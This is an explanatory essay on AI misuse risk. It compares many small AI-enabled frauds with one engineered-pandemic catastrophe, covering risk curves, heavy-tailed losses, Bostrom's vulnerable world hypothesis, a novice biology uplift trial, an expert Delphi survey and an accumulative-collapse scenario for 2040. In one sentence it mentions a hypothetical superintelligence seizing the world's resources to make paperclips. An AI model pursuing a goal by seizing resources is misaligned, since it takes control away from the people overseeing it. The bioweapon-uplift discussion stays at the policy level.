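# Many Small Harms or One Catastrophe: Two Kinds of Misuse Scenario for Widely Available AI

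## Two kinds of misuse scenario and how small harms add up

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to do harm, such as defrauding someone, breaking into a computer, faking a recording or, at the extreme, building a weapon. People who write scenarios of the future worry about it most under *mass access*, when almost anyone can use capable AI cheaply. Mass access can come through commercial services or through *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Scenario writers fear that it could lead to many small harms that add up, or to a single catastrophe. Two invented futures show the difference.

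In the first kind of scenario, no single event would stay on the front page for more than a day. A retired teacher gets a call that imitates her grandson's voice and wires $2,000 for bail. A plumber pays a fake invoice that appears to come from his supplier. Thousands of unconnected groups, using the same few downloaded models, commit ten million such frauds in a year. Banks add checks and people stop answering unknown numbers, but there is about as much fraud the next year.

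In the second scenario, AI causes little trouble for decades. Then one small group carries out a single attack, with a model's help on the steps it could not have managed alone. The attack kills a great many people and costs $10 trillion, somewhat less than a tenth of the world's current annual output.

The first future is an *aggregate-harm scenario*, in which the damage comes from very many small misuses. The second is a *single-event scenario*, in which the damage comes from one rare attack of catastrophic size. Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the conjecture that some technology could put mass destruction within reach of small groups, belongs to the second type. Some definitions of catastrophe include only this second type. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as a "single decisive event rather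 than any combination of events". By that definition, no amount of fraud could count as a catastrophe, however badly it damaged a society.

### What equal averages hide

The obvious way to compare the two futures is by *expected annual loss*, which is how often a harm occurs in a year multiplied by its average cost. Ten million frauds at $2,000 each come to $20 billion a year. If the attack would cost $10 trillion and has a 1-in-500 chance of happening in any given year, its expected annual loss is also $20 billion. A planner who ranked threats by this figure alone would have no reason to prefer preventing one over the other.

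People often define risk as probability multiplied by consequence, which Kasirzadeh lists as one of four senses of the word. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought this definition misleading because it equates a rare and enormous accident with a frequent and minor one, "clearly not the same thing at all". They proposed listing scenarios instead, each with its probability and damage. The analyst sorts the list by damage and, for each level of damage, adds up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad. These totals form a *risk curve*. Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the whole curve and treat the average as one number taken from it.

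The curves for the two futures have very different shapes. If the frauds are independent of one another, a year's losses will almost certainly exceed $19 billion and almost certainly not exceed $21 billion, so the curve drops steeply from nearly 100% to nearly zero around $20 billion. For the attack, the curve stays flat at 0.2% up to $10 trillion.

The standard deviation measures how far a typical year strays from the average. For ten million independent frauds of exactly $2,000, it is about $2,000 × √10,000,000, or $6.3 million, which is 0.03% of the annual total. For the attack, it is about $447 billion, or 22 times the annual average. Over fifty years, the frauds cost very close to $1 trillion. Over the same period, there is about a 90% chance (0.998 to the 50th power) that no attack happens and the cost is zero, and about a 10% chance that the cost is $10 trillion or more.

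This difference determines what insurers can cover. In a country of 300 million people, an insurer could cover all the frauds for about $67 a head plus expenses. If a fund collected the same $20 billion a year for the attack, after ten years it would hold $200 billion before interest, or 2% of the attack's cost. Insurers commonly judge a risk by nine criteria that Berliner published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance-industry research body, groups them as actuarial, market and societal. The actuarial criteria include the randomness, frequency, average size and maximum possible size of losses, and the attack fails on maximum size.

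The frauds meet Berliner's criteria more easily, but only while they remain independent. Insurers' recent experience with AI is a warning, although it concerns firms' liability for the AI they use, not crime. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, generative AI fails three of the criteria outright: maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry (the insurer cannot see what its customer is running). US state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. One worry is that a fault in a single widely used model could set off thousands of claims at once. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* reported that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker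 Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an upstream failure that produced a thousand losses at the same time.

The same could happen to the frauds. If most of the groups run the same model, and a new version gets past the voice check that most banks use, many of the losses will occur at the same time. A shared cause that moved the yearly number of frauds up or down by 20% would raise the standard deviation from $6.3 million to $4 billion, and pooling would not reduce it.

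Reversibility is harder to quantify. A bank can refund a $2,000 loss, but a death is permanent. Kaplan and Garrick dealt with this by treating damage as having several dimensions, such as lives and property, instead of combining them into a single dollar total. Fraud can also do permanent harm, since someone who loses a pension at 75 will not earn it back. Even if each fraud is reversible, ten years of fraud may not be, because people who have stopped trusting the telephone may not start again when the calls stop.

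Experience teaches us about the two kinds of harm at very different speeds. Kaplan and Garrick separate *frequency*, measured by counting repeated trials, from *probability*, a degree of belief. The ten million frauds are a frequency, and a bank can find out in a month whether a warning message stops fraud. The 1-in-500 chance is a probability, and experience will correct it very slowly. Fifty years without a catastrophe have a 90% chance of occurring if the true figure is 1 in 500, and a 99% chance if it is 1 in 5,000. Such a period would therefore barely help distinguish an expected loss of $20 billion a year from one of $2 billion.

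Some of this learning from repetition already happens. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) reviewed more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public record that had collected over 1,200 incidents since 2020. Hoffmann sorted the ways AI leads to harm into six mechanisms, then checked the scheme on a random sample of 200. Hoffmann argues that thorough reporting lets defenders adapt faster. But the database relies on journalists, so it over-represents incidents that attract attention and misses harms that do not come as separate events. A $2,000 fraud is the sort of incident that newspapers don't cover. Fraudsters also learn from repetition, because they find out every day which scripts work.

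### When the small harms are not all small

Real frauds do not all cost $2,000. Many kinds of loss have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few very large events make up much of the total. The simplest model of such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event costs more than *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*a*, where *m* is the smallest loss counted. With a lower exponent *a*, this chance falls more slowly as *x* grows, so the tail is heavier.

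A short calculation shows how concentrated the losses are. Events costing more than *x* make up a fraction *p* = (*m*/*x*)^*a* of all events. Their share of the total loss works out at (*m*/*x*)^(*a* − 1). Eliminating *x* from the two expressions gives the rule:

share of all losses held by the top fraction *p* of events = *p*^(1 − 1/*a*)

Newman (2005) derives the same result in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, with the exponent written as *a* + 1.

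| *a* | Share of losses from the costliest 1% of events | Share from the costliest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 34% |
| 2 | 10% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 58% |
| 1.16 | 53% | 80% |
| 1.05 | 80% | 93% |

The row for 1.16 is the "80/20 rule". With that exponent, a police force that investigated a random sample of frauds would spend 99% of its effort on frauds that account for less than half of the money.

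When *a* is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. Newman explains that any actual record of events still has one, because it contains a finite number of finite losses. But that average jumps whenever an event of unprecedented size occurs, so it is a poor guide to the next set of events. Newman estimates *a* at about 0.8 for wars between 1816 and 1980, measuring their size by battle deaths relative to population. In practice losses have a ceiling, since nobody can lose more than there is, but the calculated average then depends heavily on where the analyst puts it. Expected annual loss is therefore close to useless as a basis for comparison for harms of this kind. The variance is not finite when *a* is 2 or less, so the reassuring $6.3 million would no longer hold if the sizes of frauds had a tail that heavy.

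Heavy tails also make the two futures harder to separate. Among *n* events drawn from a Pareto distribution with tail exponent *a*, the typical size of the largest grows in proportion to *n*^(1/*a*). With ten times as many events, the largest is typically about 3 times bigger when *a* is 2, 7 times when *a* is 1.16, and 18 times when *a* is 0.8. If mass access multiplies attempts at misuse, and all the attempts come from one such distribution, then both the number of small harms and the typical size of the largest harm will grow.

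The second "if" is a big assumption. A phone scam and a biological attack need different skills and attract different people, and there is no strong reason to think one curve describes both. Newman also warns that many lopsided datasets, such as the sizes of forest fires, do not follow a pure power law, and he considers some of the paper's twelve examples unconfirmed. Anyone who fits a tail to a few years of data on AI misuse should be at least as cautious.

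### Sum, interaction and threshold

Suppose that the harms do stay small. They could still matter to a whole society in three ways, and each calls for different evidence.

Small harms could matter by *simple sum*. The total is the number of harms times their average damage, so twice as many frauds do twice the damage. A large total can still be bearable. A rich country loses more than $20 billion in many other ways without its institutions coming into question.

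Small harms could matter through *interaction*, where one harm makes another more likely or more severe. For example, records stolen in a break-in let a scam caller mention the victim's last purchase. The scam then succeeds more often, and the proceeds pay for the next break-in. If each harm leads on average to *r* further harms, and *r* is below 1, then *n* initial harms lead to a total of *n*/(1 − *r*). An *r* of 0.5 doubles the number of harms, and an *r* of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Kasirzadeh describes two forms of interaction among AI systems. In error cascades, one system builds on another's flawed output. In feedback loops, a disturbance travels around the network and grows on each pass.

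Small harms could also matter through a *threshold effect*, where a small rise in load causes a large loss of function because a limit has been reached. For example, a fraud office that can investigate 1,000 reports a day keeps up when it receives 950. If reports rise by about a tenth, to 1,050 a day, its backlog grows by 50 a day, and after a year more than 18,000 people are waiting. Kasirzadeh compares such a transition to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure, and combines threshold effects with interactions between harms in the "accumulative hypothesis" that many lesser disruptions from AI could end in the collapse of civilisation.

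Kasirzadeh says that setting a threshold for AI's social risks would take risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and continued monitoring, and defers the actual values to other work. This is reasonable, but it leaves a gap in the argument, because someone who cannot say where a threshold lies can always say that it lies just ahead. Data on incidents can help test such a claim. The harm per incident stays level as incidents multiply if harms simply add up, and climbs if they interact. If there is a threshold, the harm per incident stays level for a while and then jumps, and until that jump appears the threshold remains a conjecture.

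The benefit of reducing fraud also depends on how the harms combine. If they simply add up, each fraud prevented reduces the damage by the same amount, so halving the number of frauds halves the damage. If an office stops working properly once frauds pass a threshold, a cut of a few percent might restore it to full working order when the number is just above that threshold, but might achieve almost nothing when the number is far above it.

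### When an institution counts as destabilised

Accumulated harms *destabilise* an institution when they leave it unable to perform a function it exists to perform. Examples would be a court that can no longer decide cases, or a payment system that can no longer move money that people are willing to accept. Bad headlines and rising budgets are not enough to meet this definition. Writers on AI use the word more loosely, but a loose definition would make the claim about small harms impossible to disprove.

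Three grades of outcome follow, and a bank's instant transfers in the fraud future can illustrate all of them:

- **Absorbed**: function is unchanged. The bank refunds its victims out of ordinary profits, and transfers remain instant and free.
- **Adapted**: the institution keeps its function at a cost to honest users. The bank holds every first payment to a new recipient for 24 hours, so a tenant with a deposit to pay waits a day because of other people's crimes.
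- **Failed**: the institution loses a core function. So many transfers turn out to be fraudulent that the bank stops offering them, or customers stop trusting them and go back to cash.

The middle grade ranges from a small nuisance to near failure, and much of the burden it includes is not recorded in statistics. No one totals the hours that honest customers spend proving who they are, for example. Averages also mislead, because they can hide failures that affect only some people. If the bank requires a face scan on a recent smartphone, the transfer system has adapted for most customers but failed for those who do not own one. A grade also holds only for a given date, since an institution that is coping this year may be using up reserves or goodwill that it cannot replace.

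### Misuse, accident and structure

In the late 2010s, people who worked on AI policy usually sorted AI's dangers into misuse and accident. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) defines *misuse* risks as those that arise when people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm. *Accident* risks arise when an AI system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, the person who abused the tool or the system that went wrong. They added a third category, *structure*, for how technology shapes people's situation and incentives.

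Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example was the fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, so a better camera would not have helped. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad while the company's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide.

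Both scenarios count as misuse because both consist of deliberate acts. The contrast between small harms and one catastrophe therefore excludes accidents and structural dangers without a wrongdoer, such as AI that makes nuclear deterrence less stable. Hoffmann defines misuse more narrowly, as harm that the user intends and the developer does not, and classifies a tool built for a harmful purpose as "harm by design". The contrast here covers both categories, since a fraud victim loses the same $2,000 whether the fraudster adapted a general model or bought one made for fraud.

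Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer a test for structural risk, which is whether the danger would stay much the same if one agent behaved differently. The fraud future passes this test. Arresting any one of the thousands of groups would barely change the yearly total, because the total depends on cheap tools, weak checks and low odds of getting caught. So although each fraud is misuse, the amount of fraud is structural. The 1-in-500 chance of the attack is also structural. Stopping the group responsible would prevent that one disaster, but the chance depends on how many people could mount such an attack, and arresting one group leaves most of the others in place.

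Later writers have built on the third category. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, explores the structural risks of bringing advanced AI rapidly into many industries. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that authors often call a risk structural when it follows a *non-linear* path, in which minor failures interact and cause damage out of proportion to any one of them. By contrast, Chin describes the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as intentional, carried out by a single agent, and linear, leading directly from a capable model to mass injury.

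## An engineered pandemic: the case for planning around one disaster

People who put the single catastrophe first are usually thinking of an engineered pandemic, in which somebody designs a pathogen to be more infectious or more lethal than anything in nature and releases it. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse*, written for people choosing a career, ranks bioweapons above every other new weapon AI might help create. It rates cyberattacks much lower because even the costliest would come nowhere near causing extinction, although one might lead to something worse, such as a nuclear launch.

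A pathogen is the standard example because it copies itself. A fraudster who wants ten million victims has to reach ten million people, but someone who releases a contagious disease has to infect only a few, who then spread it to others. The damage therefore depends little on the attacker's money or manpower.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The general form of this worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and no one can put a ball back once it is drawn.

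Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining a different history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and a little glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would have led thousands of dismissed students to guess at the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the answer anyway. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, governments might have responded to the destruction of a few cities by confiscating glass and batteries and executing people on the spot for owning them.

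Under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. Countries have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. Human motives also vary widely, and while many people follow their own interests, a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

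"Devastation" has a definition too. It means that at least 15% of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people) dies, or that world output stays down by more than half for over a decade. The invented attack in the opening comparison, which cost $10 trillion, would fall far short of the output threshold.

Bostrom sorts the ways a world can be vulnerable into four types:

- Type 1, "easy nukes": a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation with it.
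- Type 2a, "safe first strike": a few powerful actors, such as states, can do devastating harm and have an incentive to do it, for example because whoever attacks first wins.
- Type 2b, "worse global warming": a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastation.
- Type 0, "surprising strangelets": a technology carries a hidden danger and causes devastation by accident, as a physics experiment might if it converted the planet into an exotic form of matter.

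Type 2b is an aggregate-harm scenario, although it comes from the theory that people most often cite for the opposite view. It resembles pollution more than fraud, because the actors are pursuing ordinary gain and may be breaking no law. As with fraud, though, the total harm is the sum of many small harms, so stopping any one actor would achieve almost nothing.

In the "easy nukes" story, civilisation falls because many people build bombs, not because of any one bomb. Bostrom notes that the world can be vulnerable even if incidents are harder to cause, provided each one is more destructive. Attackers who killed a million people at a time would have to succeed 1,200 times to reach the 15% mark. A pandemic could conceivably reach it from one release, so it fits the single-event scenario better than the nuclear example that gave Type 1 its name.

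In a Type 1 world, mass access changes the number of people who are both willing and able. To use invented figures, if one adult in 50 million is willing to release such a pathogen, there are about 120 of them among the world's 6 billion adults. If one adult in 100,000 has the skill and equipment, and skill is unrelated to motive, the expected number of people both willing and able is 0.0012, which means roughly a 1-in-800 chance that even one exists. If the able share rises to one in 1,000, the chance rises to about 1 in 9, even though nobody's intentions have changed. Much of the argument about AI and pandemics is therefore about *uplift*, the extra ability that AI gives a person over what they could do with other tools.

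Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018) is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, he doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to "easy nukes", and warns against relying too heavily on governance to prevent them.

### Why one disaster might outrank millions of frauds

The first reason to give the rare event priority is that it may be irreversible. A society that handles fraud badly can change its policies later, but one that loses a large part of its population may not recover, and extinction cannot be undone. The knowledge behind the attack is also permanent. In Bostrom's story, survivors who rebuild eventually relearn how to make glass and electric current, and then face the same danger again. Open-weight models are somewhat similar, since their developers cannot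 recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Because a civilisation-ending pandemic would be irreversible, society also couldn't learn from repeated attacks, as banks do with fraud. Safeguards have to work the first time, and there may be little time to build them. 80,000 Hours points out that nuclear weapons were used only twelve years after they were first theorised.

Another argument for planning around a pandemic is the size of the potential loss. UNICRI's *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from the United Nations' crime research institute, cites an industry estimate that scammers stole more than $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25. US regulators value the prevention of one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, 1.2 billion deaths would be a loss of $12,000 trillion, and scams at the estimated level would take about 27,000 years to match it. Some advocates also count the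 people who would never be born after an extinction, and on that view no realistic total of fraud losses could equal the harm.

The ways to engineer a pandemic may be few enough to control. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur biology, and limiting DNA manufacture to a few closely monitored providers. Similar controls wouldn't work for fraud, which needs little more than a telephone and a way to receive money.

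The case for planning around one disaster depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report that forecasting tournaments have put the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. At $10 million a death, the expected loss is between $0.8 trillion and $28 trillion. Five years of scams at the estimated rate come to $2.2 trillion. The expected loss from the catastrophe is therefore anywhere from just over a third of the loss from scams to nearly thirteen times as much, depending on which forecasters are right.

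The usual reply is that refusing to estimate a probability means treating it as zero in practice, which is also a guess and probably a worse one. That seems correct. Someone who gives equal weight to the two ends of the range gets an average of 0.18% and an expected loss of $14 trillion, still several times the loss from the scams. But almost all of that figure comes from the higher estimate, and it would barely change if the lower one were zero. When people average guesses about an enormous loss, the result depends mainly on the guess of whoever is most worried.

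This leads to the objection that expected value gives tiny probabilities too much influence. Somebody might describe a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing a quintillion future people. The expected loss is a million lives, enough to justify spending most of a safety budget on a scenario that somebody has merely described. Philosophers call the willingness to follow such reasoning *fanaticism*. A planner could avoid it by ignoring every probability below some cut-off, but the result would depend on how the planner divided up time. A 1-in-500 chance per year is roughly 1 in 180,000 per day, so a planner who dismissed each day's risk as negligible would end up dismissing the whole year's. Capping the size of the loss that counts avoids this problem, though any particular cap is hard to justify.

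The fanaticism objection is strong against arguments that rest on astronomical numbers of future people, but it has much less force against planning for a pandemic. Natural pandemics have killed millions of people within living memory. If a planner thinks a deliberate one has a 1-in-500 or even a 1-in-10,000 chance per year, that is the sort of risk engineers and insurers routinely handle.

The priority argument does not establish how much to spend, or on what. That depends less on the size of the threat than on how far the next billion dollars would reduce it, and for a disaster that has never happened, the reduction is nearly as hard to estimate as the probability. The remedies can also do harm. Bostrom writes that a *general* ability to cope with black balls of the "easy nukes" kind would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. Such a system might itself be impossible to reverse,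 so its risks need to be weighed alongside those of the pandemic. The case for cheap and narrow precautions, such as screening DNA orders, is therefore much stronger than the case for sweeping ones.

### How much AI helps a novice

Language models do very well on written biology tests. According to 80,000 Hours, several have outperformed human virologists on a test designed to measure practical laboratory knowledge. These results don't establish whether the models help a beginner in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in the largest public trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

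The study had 153 participants from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The AI group had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

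The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, narrowly missing statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher success rate in 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical one by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. They made this calculation after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main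 result.

The transcripts may help explain why models that beat experts on paper helped participants so little. The models gave usable step-by-step guidance for some tasks, but for DNA assembly they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Novices may not have known enough to spot the errors. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

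The trial is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a separate panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few participants in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In the willing-and-able calculation, an uplift of 1.4 would raise a 1-in-800 chance to about 1 in 570, and an uplift of 2.6 would raise it to about 1 in 300, both far smaller increases than the hundredfold jump in the invented example.

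That calculation applies poorly to a real attack and could err in either direction. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, steps that would defeat many people. But the trial measured the average novice, and the danger comes from an unusual one. A person with some training could judge the models' answers and might gain more from them. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, and that both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

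The models have improved since the summer of 2025, so a result from then may no longer hold. Hong and colleagues point to newer systems, built for biology, that make significantly fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, one of the things that held participants back.

In May 2025, before the trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models participants later used, under stricter safeguards than its earlier models. It did so because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold in the company's safety policy, which is that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Being unable to rule out a danger requires much less evidence than demonstrating one, so the trial's small average effect does not show that the precaution was mistaken.

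### What 272 experts were asked to count

With so little direct evidence, planners turn to expert opinion. Saeri and colleagues ran the largest recent exercise, a *Delphi study*, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and was published in June 2026. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. The study covered 24 risks from AI, and members rated the severity of only those on which they had expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

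A catastrophic outcome meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the average probability of catastrophe was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.8% for false information. Eighteen of the 24 risks were at 10% or more. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures, the probability for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%. In that scenario, every risk stayed at 5% or above, and five stayed above 10%. Fraud and scams were not among those five, so their probability must lie between 5% and 10%.

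The study's categories do not match the two kinds of misuse, so the first two figures cannot be used to compare them. "False information" in this study means errors that AI systems spread *inadvertently*, and deliberate disinformation is a separate entry. "Weapons and cyberattacks" groups engineered pathogens with autonomous weapons and cheap malware, so the 21% is not the probability of a pandemic.

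The panel may also have been inclined to worry. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often assign extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more concerned than their peers. They describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

A deeper problem is that the $100 billion may not refer to a single event. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* described a catastrophic outcome as "an event" of that size, but the study's question did not mention an event. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, the question was how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a given risk over the next five years. Taken literally, that covers all the harm the risk causes between 2025 and 2030, whether it comes from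 one disaster or ten million small incidents.

On the literal reading, scams easily meet the $100 billion threshold. The worldwide estimate of $442 billion is more than four times that amount, though it includes scams that didn't use AI. If AI accounted for 23% of the total, one year would be enough. Over five years at the same rate, a share of less than 5% would be enough. Even the invented fraud scenario, at $20 billion a year, would reach $100 billion at the end of the fifth year. At least one panel member did this calculation, writing that AI scams "already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year".

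AI's share of the losses is open to dispute. Fraudsters who use a model to write messages may be stealing money they would have stolen anyway, and only the extra losses are attributable to AI. Another panel member asked, about a different risk, whether the study meant absolute harm or harm compared with a world without AI. Either way, scams fail the test under the event reading, because no single scam comes close to $100 billion.

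The designers seem to have had totals at least partly in mind. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot because some risks already did more damage than that each year. This is a reason to raise the threshold only if yearly totals count towards it. Yet the scale they gave the panel describes the top level of financial loss, which begins at $100 billion, as "economic collapse to global economic collapse". That sum is less than 0.1% of a year's world output. An expert might therefore say that scams have already caused a catastrophe if they went by the dollar figure, but would say that scams almost certainly won't cause one if they went by the description.

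An average of 5% to 10% for fraud could result from those two readings. If one expert in fifteen had given catastrophe all 100 points and the others had given it none, the average would be just under 7%, even though no expert had given an answer near that figure. More probably, most of the panel pictured some kind of collapse or thought AI's extra contribution was small, but the published average is consistent with all of these explanations.

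The same doubt applies to the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. One expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, and so had passed the financial threshold without any single disaster. Axios presented the result as a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions, but part of that estimate may instead reflect ordinary computer crime, added up over five years. The threshold for deaths is also much higher than the financial one: at $10 million a death, a million deaths is a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times as much. A planner deciding whether to put the pandemic ahead of the scams would need the panel's separate answers for deaths and dollars, and for the worst single event as well as the five-year total.

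## The "perfect storm" of 2040: the case that small harms can end in collapse

Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, argues that enough small harms could weaken a society so much that it would not survive a shock from which it would once have recovered. Kasirzadeh therefore disputes the assumption behind putting the pandemic ahead of the scams, which is that scams, however numerous, cannot lead to anything equally bad.

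### Two routes to an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is one in which humanity dies out or suffers a decline from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause one. Under the *decisive hypothesis*, an artificial superintelligence (an AI more capable than humans) causes it through an abrupt, large-scale event. In the standard example, a system whose goal is to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Under the *accumulative hypothesis*, smaller disruptions build up and gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

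These hypotheses do not exactly match the two kinds of misuse scenario. An engineered pandemic is a single event, but people could cause one without any superintelligence. The accumulative hypothesis covers not only misuse but also harms that nobody intends, such as mass unemployment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview that applies the same division to "systemic" risks, notes that such risks can arise even when every AI system works as designed.

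### From a disturbance to a collapse

Kasirzadeh treats the world as a system, a set of connected parts whose interactions can have effects that no part would have alone. The parts that matter most to the argument are the economy, politics and the military. A collapse develops in four stages, which the invented fraud future can illustrate:

1. *Perturbation.* Something goes wrong in one place. A new model gets past one bank's voice check.
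2. *Propagation.* The trouble spreads along existing connections. Other banks use the same check, so they lose money too.
3. *Amplification.* The effects grow as they spread. Customers stop answering calls from their banks, including the calls that warn them about fraud, so more of them fall victim.
4. *Critical transition.* One more disturbance, perhaps a small one, pushes the system into a different state. A rumour about one bank leads customers everywhere to withdraw their savings.

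Many disturbances die out before the fourth stage because somebody corrects them. In this example, the banks could replace the voice check. The accumulative hypothesis therefore also depends on the assumption that a society becomes less able to correct itself as the damage mounts.

### The world of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By 2040 in this scenario, AI assistants make decisions for people and keep them company, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data over a vast network.

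In the 2040 scenario, manipulation has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Faked recordings and false stories are everywhere. AI assistants and agents feed each person propaganda and adjust it based on their responses, and every success makes the next attempt easier.

Insecurity takes several forms. Criminals break into household devices to steal identities, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids and communications. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can no longer be sure that a message from someone they trust is real.

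Surveillance has spread from authoritarian states to democracies, and people censor themselves because they assume somebody is watching. Governments respond to resistance with more surveillance, which further weakens democratic institutions.

The economy is unstable too. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Trade has split into a US-led bloc and a China-centred one, while automated trading amplifies market swings. Rights have eroded because AI systems constantly collect personal data and single people out for unfair scrutiny, often with nobody accountable.

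Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order together. AI systems in healthcare and communications begin to fail. Governments are too absorbed in their own crises to respond jointly, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh ends the story with irreversible collapse as a real possibility but not a certainty.

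The story shows what an accumulative collapse might look like, but it is not evidence that one is likely. It has about six steps between the attack and a permanent collapse: blackout, market crash, unrest, failed cooperation, war and failure to recover. If each had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole sequence would be about 12%. That calculation counts against this particular story more than against the hypothesis, since other sequences could also end in collapse. Kasirzadeh claims only that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. This is a modest claim, since nobody knows how plausible the decisive hypothesis is.

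### When the whole is worse than the sum

A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that interact, so that together they do more harm than they would separately. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks the argument into three claims that a critic can examine one at a time:

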